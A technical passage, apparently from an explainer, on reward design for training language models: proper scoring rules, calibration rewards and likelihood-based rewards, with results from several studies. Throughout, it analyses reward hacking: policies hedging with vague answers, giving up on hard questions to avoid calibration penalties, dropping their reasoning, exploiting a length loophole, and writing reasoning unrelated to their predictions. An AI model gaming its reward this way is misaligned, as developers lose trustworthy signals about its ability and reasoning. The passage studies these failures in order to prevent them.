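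As a remedy, they stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled new responses and kept those with correct answers. For each one, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that response would move the model's weights. They sorted the gradients into two clusters and had a strong language model read 16 responses from each to determine which cluster contained the guesses. Training on responses the method rated as sound raised test accuracy to 53.5 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for a random selection of correct responses.

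The method needs extra computation for the gradients and a judge that can recognise bad reasoning in the samples. It also has to start early. In a related experiment on mathematics, it became less accurate once more than 90 per cent of the responses exploited the reward, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

Developers can avoid most of this by removing multiple-choice questions from the training data or rewriting them so that the policy has to supply the answer. Removing them leaves less training data, and rewriting them means the comparator again has to recognise a correct answer in different words.

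## Hedging and proper scoring rules

A comparator can work as the developer intended and still reward a policy for misreporting what it has learned. Suppose the policy has learned that Mary is a nurse in 50 per cent of the documents, a doctor in 30 per cent and a therapist in 20 per cent. Under some reward formulas, its expected reward is highest when it reports these probabilities. Under others, it is higher when the policy gives *nurse* as certain, or hedges with an answer vague enough to earn some credit whatever the document says. A developer can work out from the formula which of these earns the most before training starts.

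### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule gives a score S(p, i) to a forecaster who stated the probabilities p before outcome i occurred. If the outcomes really occur with probabilities q, the average score is

S(p, q) = Σ q_i S(p, i)

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A scoring rule is proper if S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q) for every p and q, so that no false report scores higher on average than the truth. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. A rule that always gives the same score is proper but not strictly proper, because every false report scores as well as the truth.

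The log score, S(p, i) = ln p_i, is strictly proper. The proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the outcomes that can occur,

S(p, q) − S(q, q) = Σ q_i ln(p_i / q_i) ≤ Σ q_i (p_i / q_i − 1) = Σ p_i − 1 ≤ 0

The first inequality becomes an equality only if p_i = q_i for each of these outcomes, so any other report scores strictly less.

The proof holds q fixed, which is why it needs an external target.

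### The hospital example under each reward

The table gives the average result for four possible reports about Mary.

| Stated probabilities (*nurse*, *doctor*, *therapist*) | Stated probability of the true word | Log score | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | −∞ | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.48 | −1.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.38 | −1.03 | 0.62 |
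| One third each | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.67 |

A reward equal to the probability the policy gave to the true word pushes the policy toward certainty. The average reward is 0.5 × p(*nurse*) + 0.3 × p(*doctor*) + 0.2 × p(*therapist*), so the policy gains whenever it moves probability from another word to *nurse*. An exact-match reward has the same average if the policy draws its guess from the stated probabilities, so it pushes the policy in the same direction.

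The Brier penalty, like the log score, favours the honest report. It adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting the true word as 1 and the others as 0. Its average is 0.62 + Σ (p_i − q_i)², which is lowest only when p = q, so the Brier penalty is also strictly proper.

The policy's certainty does no harm if the developer only wants its best guess. It matters if anyone will rely on the probabilities, because the policy gives a word that is correct half the time the same probability as one that is always correct. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise optimises accuracy, and predicts that the resulting model will be overconfident.

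Subtracting the probability the model gave to its choice makes such a reward proper. *SanSi* (2026) does this when training a model to choose among listed options. If the policy for Mary gives *nurse* a probability of 0.8 and *doctor* and *therapist* 0.1 each, guessing *nurse* now earns 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 on average, while *doctor* earns 0.2 and *therapist* 0.1. Training therefore makes *nurse* less common until the policy's probabilities match the true frequencies, where all three average rewards are zero.

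With c_a as 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, the average update for this reward is

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²

which is half a step down the Brier penalty. In three runs, *SanSi*'s accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary supervised training, and its confidence was slightly better calibrated each time. Where the correct option is known and the model doesn't reason first, minimising the Brier penalty directly reaches the same optimum with less noise, as *Narrow Decision Models* points out.

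### Vague answers and lists

Hedging increases reward when a comparator gives partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a reward that gives partial credit. A separate model turns the output and the reference text into vectors, and the reward depends on how similar the vectors are.

Suppose such a comparator gives 1 for the right job, 0.3 for a different job and 0.7 for "healthcare worker", whichever job is right. (These similarities are invented.) The average rewards are

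- *nurse*: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65
- "healthcare worker": 0.70

The vague answer is true, but it hides that the policy assigns a higher probability to *nurse* than to *doctor*. A specific guess that is right with probability p earns p + 0.3(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.7 only if p is above 0.57. The policy would therefore make specific guesses on easy words and hedge on hard ones, where a developer would most like to see it reason.

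The semantic-reward method gives no reward for similarities up to a threshold τ and rescales the rest to (s − τ)/(1 − τ). The threshold is meant to keep poor outputs from adding noise to training, but it can also affect hedging. With τ at 0.3, "healthcare worker" still scores higher than the alternative, 0.57 to 0.5. With τ at 0.5, it scores lower, 0.4 to 0.5, and the two tie at τ = 0.4. A high threshold also gives no reward for near misses, so a weak policy gets less guidance.

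A model can also hedge by listing several answers. Under a reward for recall, "nurse, doctor, therapist" scores 1.0 every time. F1, which also counts precision, gives this list only 0.5, the same as *nurse* alone. But "nurse, doctor" contains the right job in 80 per cent of documents and scores two thirds in each of those, or 0.53 on average. F1 therefore removes the advantage of long lists but still gives a short one a slightly higher average score than the best single guess.

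### Why shorter predictions pay

The exact-match reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training leaves no room for vague answers, but it pays the same for a correct prediction of any length. For a prediction of k tokens, the average reward is the probability that all of them are right:

V(k) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × ... × P(x_k | x₁, ..., x_k₋₁)

Each extra factor is at most 1, so V(k) never rises as k grows. Whenever the longer prediction is right, its first token is right too. If "nurse" earns 0.5 on average and "in" follows it in 40 per cent of cases, "nurse in" earns only 0.2. The best policy stops after one token unless it is certain of what follows, and even then continuing gains nothing.

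This follows from the formula, but Dong and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. Their prompt asked for only the next token, so the policy had little to shorten. They also tried a reward that checked only the first token, and it performed about as well as the main one. The incentive could matter more in RLPT, whose prefix reward also accepts predictions of different lengths.

Giving one point for every correct token before the first mistake would reverse the incentive, because another guess could raise the reward but not lower it. The developer can also remove the choice by deciding in advance which passage to score.

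### Scoring a whole text

For a fixed passage, the log score is the usual choice because it needs only the probability the model gave to the passage that occurred. Shao and Meng's team call such a rule "local" and cite Bernardo's 1979 proof that every proper local rule has the form A ln p_i + B(i). Using the stated probability itself as the score is also local, but it isn't proper, as the example about Mary shows.

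Computing the Brier score requires the probability of every text that could have occurred. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens, so summing their squared probabilities is infeasible. The spherical score has the same problem because it divides the probability of the true outcome by the Euclidean length of the probability vector.

Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by applying both rules to one token at a time, given the true text before it. Each score then depends only on the model's probabilities for the tokens in its vocabulary. The total remains strictly proper, because a model that gives every next token its true probability also gives every whole text its true probability.

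The log score still worked best for training translation and summarisation models from scratch, but the other two were more useful for fine-tuning. When the researchers taught LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, replacing the log score with the Brier score raised its BLEU score for English-to-German translation from 25.4 to 29.2. Fine-tuning a smaller translation model with either alternative raised BLEU but made the log score considerably worse, so whether that model improved depends on which measure is used.

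Rules with the same optimum can thus train different models, partly because they penalize small errors differently. Shao's team give an example with 100 possible labels, where one has a probability of 0.901 and the other 99 have 0.001 each. A model that puts all its probability on the first label loses about 0.01 on the Brier score and 0.0001 on the spherical score, but its log score is minus infinity. Because the log score is unbounded, it strongly discourages models from ruling out rare labels, but it also causes trouble when developers combine it with a reward for correct answers.

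### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

A policy that reasons before answering usually gives one answer, not a probability for every alternative. It can still write down how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for both in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which they published in July 2025. If the policy gives an answer with confidence c, the reward is

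- 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct
- −c² if it is wrong

This reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. The policy maximizes its average reward by stating the true probability p that its answer is right, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². For Mary, it averages 0.25 by answering *nurse* with confidence 0.5, 0.09 by answering *doctor* with confidence 0.3, and 0 by answering *nurse* with confidence 1.

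Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so many could not be answered with certainty. They also trained on mathematics in a separate run. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group.

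| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward only (%) | Accuracy, RLCR (%) | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, same models | 53.9 | 56.2 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

When trained with the correctness reward alone, the model stated confidence above 0.9 for nearly all its HotpotQA answers. RLCR largely corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate classifier that predicted whether the ordinary model's answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but it requires running a second large model. RLCR's confidence was still far from reliable on unfamiliar questions, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

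The Brier penalty works here because it is bounded. A proper scoring rule makes the policy honest about a given event, but in this setting the policy chooses the event, since the confidence refers to its own answer. It could answer *banana* with confidence 0, which is a perfect forecast and incurs no penalty. This resembles a policy choosing to be scored on easy passages. The reward for correctness has to be large enough to make a real attempt worthwhile:

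| Reward for correctness, plus | *Nurse*, confidence 0.5 | *Doctor*, confidence 0.3 | *Banana*, confidence 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier penalty, doubled | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Log score | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness reward must be at least as large as the maximum amount by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence c. For the Brier penalty, this difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no finite reward is enough. The doubled penalty shows that a bounded difference is also a problem if the bound is larger than the reward.

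In a toy task, the policy had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy, compared with 34.4 per cent accuracy under RLCR. On HotpotQA, the log version didn't fall into this behaviour and reached 59.5 per cent accuracy, so Damani's group suggested that such hacking might not happen on many real datasets.

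Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that it does happen on some. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
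| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The policy gave up mostly on the harder questions, with replies such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. This roughly matches the formulas, under which giving up earns a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 50 per cent with the doubled penalty, or below about 65 per cent with the log score. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On another, accuracy fell only slightly even for hard problems, so a policy doesn't always learn to give up when the reward favours it.

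The answer key was external throughout, but the policy exploited the way the reward weighed accuracy against calibration. Some developers might prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is right one time in five, but a policy that stops attempting hard questions also stops learning to solve them.

Tan and colleagues relate safe rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right exceeds t. RLCR's reward equals the average score over many such quizzes, in which low values of t are more common and the policy answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. An honest policy can't lower its expected reward by making its best attempt, because it declines every quiz where it would expect to lose points by answering. The log score can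 also be made safe in practice. Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of about 0.19, which removes the incentive to give up at any confidence above 1/203, and saw no sign of hacking.

Longer answers contain many claims, so a single confidence figure is not very informative. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) scored such text by how it affected a reader's predictions. The policy wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The policy's reward was the log of the probability the reader assigned to the true answer.

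Listing every possibility doesn't help much under this reward. A paragraph that only names three jobs for Mary might lead the reader to assign each a probability of one third, which scores −1.10, while a paragraph that conveys the true frequencies scores −1.03. In Band's experiments, Llama 2 7B became much better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. However, the reward depends on the reader, so a policy might learn phrases that make that reader overconfident in the right direction.

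### Using samples instead of probabilities

A developer can also estimate a proper score from the policy's guesses, without asking for probabilities or reading them from the network. The policy guesses the next word twice. Its reward is 1 for each guess that matches the document, minus 1 if the guesses match each other. A policy that always guesses *nurse* averages 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, while one that guesses at the true frequencies averages 0.38 + 0.38 − 0.38 = 0.38. These averages equal 1 minus the Brier penalty. Computing the reward only requires comparing short strings, and there is no scorer that training could change.

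Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, use the fact that samples can estimate the Brier score to evaluate a model that has no explicit probabilities. Their model predicts several tokens at once as a single vector, and nobody can list all possible vectors. For training, they use the energy score:

S(P, y) = E‖x′ − x″‖^α − 2 E‖x − y‖^α

Here x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from the model's distribution P, y is the true vector, and α is usually 1. The first term rewards samples for differing from one another, and the second rewards them for being close to y. The rule is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2. If every pair of different words were the same distance apart, it would reduce to the Brier score.

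Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning on ordinary text. In energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), the policy writes several continuations of a passage, and a frozen copy of the starting model turns each one into a vector. The reward for a continuation is

r = 2 × (similarity to the true continuation) − 2 × (average similarity to the policy's other continuations)

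The subtraction removes the advantage of the vague answer about Mary. If the policy always says "healthcare worker", that answer earns 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 1 = −0.6 on average. A guess of *nurse* would earn 2 × 0.65 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1 on average, and *doctor* and *therapist* would also earn more than −0.6. Training therefore moves the policy away from the vague answer. Once its guesses follow the true frequencies, the two terms cancel on average for any answer. The policy also can't gain by stopping early, because its continuations all have the same length as the true one.

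Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with other ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. The loss in the table is the average log-likelihood loss on held-out solutions.

| Training | Loss (lower is better) | Programs correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.338 | 48.4 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 0.289 | 48.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 0.774 | 53.5 |
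| EBFT | 0.207 | 54.8 |

Reinforcement learning with tests made the model write more correct programs but made its predictions of real solutions much worse. Using BLEU as the reward for translation had a similar effect, raising the loss from 1.87 to 2.45, while EBFT lowered it to 1.67. Surprisingly, EBFT also achieved a lower loss than ordinary training, which minimises this loss directly. Part of the advantage came from mixing some ordinary training into EBFT, but on the programming problems EBFT had the lower loss even without it, at about 0.25. On raw code without instructions, the two methods had almost the same loss.

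The lower loss on held-out text makes it unlikely that the policy merely learned to fool the frozen network. But the guarantee is weaker than the log score's, because EBFT's reward is strictly proper only if the vectors capture every difference between distributions of text. Jelassi's group assume that their vectors nearly do. Their experiments normalised the first term of the reward but not the second, so the proof doesn't apply exactly. The main runs scored continuations of only eight tokens, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters.

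## When the policy's own probabilities measure the fit

EBFT needs a frozen network to compare texts. A simpler option is to use the policy's own probabilities. The policy reasons about a question, the training program appends the reference answer, and the reward depends on the probability the policy assigns to that answer. This requires no parser to extract the policy's own answer and no judge to decide whether it matches the reference, so the policy can't exploit errors in either. The target is still external, but the scorer is the policy or a recent copy of it, so training can raise the reward by changing the scorer as well as by improving the reasoning.

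### Turning a probability into a reward

Let x be the question, z the reasoning and a* the reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the probability directly, in a method called VeriFree:

r = P(a* | x, z)

VeriFree's reward equals the average reward under an exact-match rule. Suppose the document says *nurse*, and after some reasoning the policy would answer *nurse* 80 per cent of the time. Exact match gives a reward of 1 in 80 per cent of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.8 every time. Zhou and Liu's team prove that the steadier reward makes the updates less noisy. Their method raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 33.3 to 46.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, and training with a separate model that checked the answers raised it to 47.0.

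When the reward is the product of the token probabilities in a long answer, a single unlikely token can bring it close to zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities instead. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the average for the same answer computed without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 per cent after RLPR, 49.4 after VeriFree and 52.6 after training with rule-based checks.

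Taking the logarithm of the probability gives the log score, which is proper. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from this reward and refine it in a method called JEPO, which scores a group of n chains of thought together:

r = log [ (P(a* | x, z₁) + ... + P(a* | x, z_n)) / n ]

Suppose one chain gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their log scores average −1.20, but the policy's overall chance of answering correctly is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. JEPO's group reward gets closer to this second value as n grows, so it penalises a policy less for trying an approach that fails.

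*NOVER* (2025) ranks the reasoning chains in a group by the perplexity of the reference answer given each chain. A copy of the policy computes this perplexity, and every 100 steps the copy's weights move a tenth of the way towards the policy's. The paper argues that the model is not both athlete and referee, because the copy only measures agreement with an objective answer. The answer is objective, but the measurement still depends on weights that training changes.

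*NOVER*'s formula also seems to contain a loophole. It calculates perplexity as exp(L/N), where L is the average loss on the answer's tokens and N is 1 plus the logarithm of the number of tokens in the reasoning. The paper introduces N to reduce a length bias. But N is about 5.6 for 100 tokens and 7.9 for 1,000, so the longer chain ranks above the shorter one even if its loss is up to 41 per cent higher. A separate efficiency reward goes to chains that are both shorter and better than another, but it doesn't help the short chain here, because the formula ranks that chain lower. The length limit, between 512 and 2,048 tokens depending on the task, restricts how much a policy could gain from padding.

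### Training the thought and training the answer

The average reward for a question is

J = Σ P(z | x) r(z)

where the sum runs over all possible chains of thought. With an answer key and a fixed rule, r(z) doesn't depend on the policy's weights. Here it does, so by the product rule the gradient has two parts:

∇J = Σ r(z) ∇P(z | x) + Σ P(z | x) ∇r(z)

Because ∇P = P ∇ log P, this is the average, over chains sampled from the policy, of

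r(z) ∇ log P(z | x) + ∇r(z)

The part with ∇ log P(z | x) is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes chains with a high reward more likely. The part with ∇r(z) changes the scorer. For the log-probability reward, it is

∇r(z) = ∇ log P(a* | x, z)

which is ordinary next-token training on the reference answer, with the chain of thought as part of the prompt. VeriFree has the same term multiplied by P(a* | x, z).

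A rising reward can mean that the policy's reasoning has improved, or that the policy has learned to produce the reference answer regardless of the reasoning before it. This is much less dangerous than using the policy's probabilities to score a model-generated target, because the policy could then earn reward by becoming certain of an arbitrary answer such as *banana*. With a fixed reference, changes to the scorer can raise the reward only by making the true answer more probable, and a policy that does this on new questions has learned something useful.

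The policy might still learn to reason badly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chain that ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability reward trains the policy at full weight to answer 6 after this chain, so the answer no longer follows from the reasoning. If the policy gives 6 a probability of only 0.01, VeriFree applies a hundredth of that weight. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this difference explains why VeriFree did better than JEPO in comparisons with ordinary correctness rewards.

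A developer can also leave out the answer term by treating the reward as a constant during the update, as RLP and *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) both do. Piao and Park trained a Qwen2.5 model on the same data with either a log-likelihood reward or a binary correct-or-incorrect reward. The model averaged 36.4 per cent accuracy on general benchmarks with the likelihood reward and 34.6 with the binary one, and the two rewards tied at 31.5 on mathematics and science. A likelihood reward can thus be useful even without direct training on the answer. The scorer still changes, but only as a side effect of sharing its weights with the model that writes the reasoning.

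### Short answers and long proofs

The most thorough comparison of these rewards is by Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, on four datasets. Two contained mathematics problems with short answers (about 7,000 in MATH and about 39,000 in DeepScaleR). The other two contained long reference texts that no simple program can check (about 50,000 mathematical proofs in one and 50,000 responses to general instructions in the other).

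The table shows results for Llama. "Most likely" means the model chose the most probable token at each step, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training | MATH, most likely answer correct (%) | MATH, sampled answer correct (%) | MATH, perplexity of true answer | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
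| Correct-or-incorrect reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability (similar to RLPR) | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On short answers, with 32 attempts per question, all the likelihood rewards did about as well as the correctness reward, as long as the model gave its most likely answer. With four attempts, the log-probability reward did slightly worse than the correctness reward in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Each result averages only two runs, so small differences mean little.

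The log-probability reward did worse when answers were sampled, as expected, because training on a proper score leaves some probability on less likely answers. But a policy trained on it rarely rules out the true answer. The probability reward is almost the same whether the true answer has a probability of 0.01 or zero, so models trained on it were often confidently wrong and had much higher perplexity.

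The probability reward failed completely on proofs. At the starting model's average loss of 1.29 nats per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of around 10⁻¹¹². One chain of thought may make the proof a thousand times more likely than another, but both rewards are practically zero, so they provide no usable training signal. The log-probability rewards for the same two chains differ by 6.9.

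Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only the log-probability reward performs well in every setting. Averaging the token probabilities came close, with nearly the same perplexity on proofs and better accuracy when answers were sampled. They found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward when models gave their most likely answers.

### Why the reasoning disappeared

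Oddly, the rewards that succeeded on proofs also made the models almost stop reasoning. With the log-probability reward, Llama's chains of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, of which about 5 were formatting. Qwen's shrank from 226 to 5. Both models then predicted proofs about as well as models given ordinary fine-tuning without any reasoning. The same happened on general instructions. On mathematics problems with short answers, the chains also shrank at first but later recovered.

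To find the cause, Kwiatkowski's team generated 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 questions before any training. For the same question, longer chains tended to make the reference answer less likely. On proofs, this pattern disappeared when they pooled all the questions, but the training algorithm compares only chains written for the same question, so it favoured the shorter ones. The starting model in Dong's experiments had a similar problem: its predictions became far worse when it reasoned first.

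They tried three remedies:

- A stronger KL penalty kept the chains long by holding the policy close to the starting model, but made its predictions of the reference texts worse.
- A penalty for every token below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same effect.
- A warm start taught the model to predict reference answers that followed its own chains of thought, before reinforcement learning began. The chains then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but the predictions only matched ordinary fine-tuning.

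Whether the shrinking of the reasoning counts as reward hacking depends on what the reward is for. If the task is to predict proofs, it isn't hacking. The models predicted unseen proofs better than before, and the remedies that preserved the reasoning made those predictions worse, so dropping the reasoning was a correct response to the reward, at least at that stage of training. If the developer wanted to teach the model to reason, the reward was a poor measure of that goal, since it could rise while the reasoning vanished. Even then, the policy's reward rose because its reasoning had been making its predictions worse, not because it exploited an error in the comparison.

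The reward could keep rising without any reasoning because the gradient has two parts. Once the chain is nearly empty, the reinforcement term has little left to improve, but the answer term continues to train the model on the proofs. The result is ordinary fine-tuning that uses much more computation. Developers can see this immediately by comparing the model with one fine-tuned on the same texts, but not by looking at the rising reward curve.

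Longer training may change the outcome. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually predicted long proofs better than ordinary fine-tuning did. According to Kwiatkowski's team, Tang's team trained for about ten times as long as they did, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Short chains might therefore be a temporary optimum that the policy leaves once longer chains become useful. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest another possibility, that a long answer gives the model enough room to reason internally while it writes. Written reasoning would then matter most for short answers, which fits their results, but they didn't test this directly.

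### One answer, one wording

Likelihood rewards also depend on the exact words of the reference. If the reference is "Mary is a nurse", reasoning that leads the policy to say "She works as a nurse" may get a low reward, even though the answer is right. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that such rewards make policies overfit to the reference wording and produce less varied answers.

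Their remedy adds a bonus for the answer a that the policy writes. Let r(a*) and r(a) be the average token probabilities of the reference answer a* and the policy's answer after the same reasoning. The bonus is proportional to r(a*) − r(a) if this difference is positive and no larger than a set fraction of r(a*). The idea is that two answers that are about equally likely after the same reasoning probably mean the same thing.

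That assumption looks risky. Suppose the reference is *nurse*, and the policy gives *nurse* a probability of 0.5 and *doctor* 0.3. If the permitted difference is at least 0.2, answering *doctor* earns a bonus and answering *nurse* earns none. This reward therefore creates a small incentive to give a plausible wrong answer, which the basic likelihood reward didn't do.

This did no obvious damage to benchmark scores. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.3 per cent on six reasoning benchmarks when trained with DARL and 50.0 with RLPR, although a single mathematics competition accounted for most of the gain. The gain was larger on programming, at about 12 points, where many different programs can be correct. Huang and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the reference answers, and DARL's policy gave the paraphrases a higher probability than RLPR's did.

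### Rewards that bypass the reasoning

Even if a policy keeps writing chains of thought, its reward may not depend on them. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, call this reward bypass and prove two theorems about it. Let C be the context, τ the policy's reasoning and Y the next word. The policy writes τ after reading only C, and τ has no influence on the document, so once C is known, τ adds no further information about Y:

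P(Y | C, τ) = P(Y | C)

According to one theorem, a perfect scorer that reads both the context and the reasoning gives the next word the probability P(Y | C) whatever the reasoning contains. Every chain of thought then gets the same reward, so the reinforcement term averages zero.

The other theorem concerns rewards that depend only on the policy's final answer, such as the exact-match reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training. The policy can learn to predict the word directly from the context and ignore its own reasoning. Training can continue to improve the answer while the term that shapes the reasoning falls to zero. Some policies with the highest possible reward therefore write reasoning that has nothing to do with the prediction.

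Neither theorem shows that this happens in practice. Reasoning adds no information, but it adds computation, and a real model may need several written steps to work out what the context implies. Kwiatkowski's results on MATH fit this. Llama trained with the log-probability reward reasoned first and reached a perplexity of 2.2 on the true answers, compared with 2.6 after fine-tuning without reasoning. The theorem about scorers applies more closely as the scorer approaches a perfect predictor. Both theorems are reasons not to treat high rewards as evidence that the reasoning is sound or that the model used it.

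### A scorer that sees only the reasoning

Shen's team block the direct route by hiding the context from the scorer. The policy reads the context and describes what could come next. A frozen language model then reads only this description and predicts the next word, and the reward is the probability it gives to the first token of the true word. Anything in the context that helps the prediction must appear in the policy's description.

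The example about Mary comes from this paper. A Qwen model already assigned *nurse* a higher probability than *doctor*, and Shen and Xu's group worry that rewarding a single answer trains a policy to argue that *nurse* is the only possibility. They want the policy to describe the whole range of plausible words instead.

The basic reward, BOW-Core, doesn't quite encourage descriptions that lead the scorer to the true frequencies, because it uses the probability itself and not its logarithm. In the Mary example, such a description again averages 0.38, while one that makes the scorer certain of *nurse* averages 0.5. In training, some descriptions did shrink to a few candidate words or to a favourite answer with slightly more prose around it.

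The full method, BOW-Reg, therefore adds a breadth penalty:

R = P(Y | τ) − α × Σ |P(w | τ) − P(w | C)|

Here P is the frozen scorer's probability, the sum runs over possible next words w, and α is 0.1. The penalty discourages descriptions that move the scorer's predictions far from those it would make from the context alone. For Mary, if the context-only predictions match the true frequencies, certainty about *nurse* now scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40, still above the balanced description's 0.38. The balanced description would score higher only if α were above 0.12. (In the experiments, Shen's team flattened the scorer's probabilities before computing the reward, so the actual balance was different.) The penalty also depends on the scorer's predictions from the context alone, so if those are biased towards *nurse*, the policy will learn to preserve that bias.

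They trained two models on about 45,000 positions in narrative texts, chosen because predicting the next word required some reasoning. For comparison, they also trained the same models with an exact-match reward and with an information-gain reward, a simplified version of RLP that uses a frozen baseline. The table gives the average over ten reasoning benchmarks and the score on SharedRef, which tests how models handle ambiguous references, as percentages.

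| Training | Reasoning, Qwen 7B | Reasoning, Llama 8B | SharedRef, Qwen 7B | SharedRef, Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.7 | 67.1 | 36.1 | 14.1 |
| Exact match | 66.4 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 13.7 |
| Information gain | 69.6 | 66.9 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| BOW-Core | 69.7 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 21.2 |
| BOW-Reg | 70.8 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 29.1 |

BOW hardly improved general reasoning over the untrained models, but it avoided the decline caused by the exact-match reward. Its advantage was much larger in handling ambiguity. On a test that asks for definitions of words with several meanings, BOW-Reg reduced the share of Qwen's responses that covered only one meaning from 48 to 32 per cent, while the information-gain reward raised it to 61 per cent. This suggests that the comparison rewards can make a policy commit to one interpretation too early, although the simplified baseline limits what we can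 conclude about RLP.

People also compared the reasoning of four Qwen models in 150 contexts, with ties allowed. They preferred BOW-Reg's reasoning for comprehensiveness 83 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for BOW-Core and 25 per cent for exact match. When asked which description best matched the word they expected, they chose BOW-Core's 81 per cent of the time and BOW-Reg's 41 per cent. The breadth penalty therefore has a drawback, because a description that keeps several options open is less useful to someone who wants a single prediction.

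Hiding the context ensures that the rewarded information is in the text, but not that the text is an honest account of how the policy made its prediction. The policy could guess *nurse* immediately and then write a balanced paragraph that happens to lead the scorer to the same answer. A description that just repeats a leaked answer would also score well. Because the scorer is frozen, the policy can't gradually develop a private code with it, as it might with a scorer that shares its weights.

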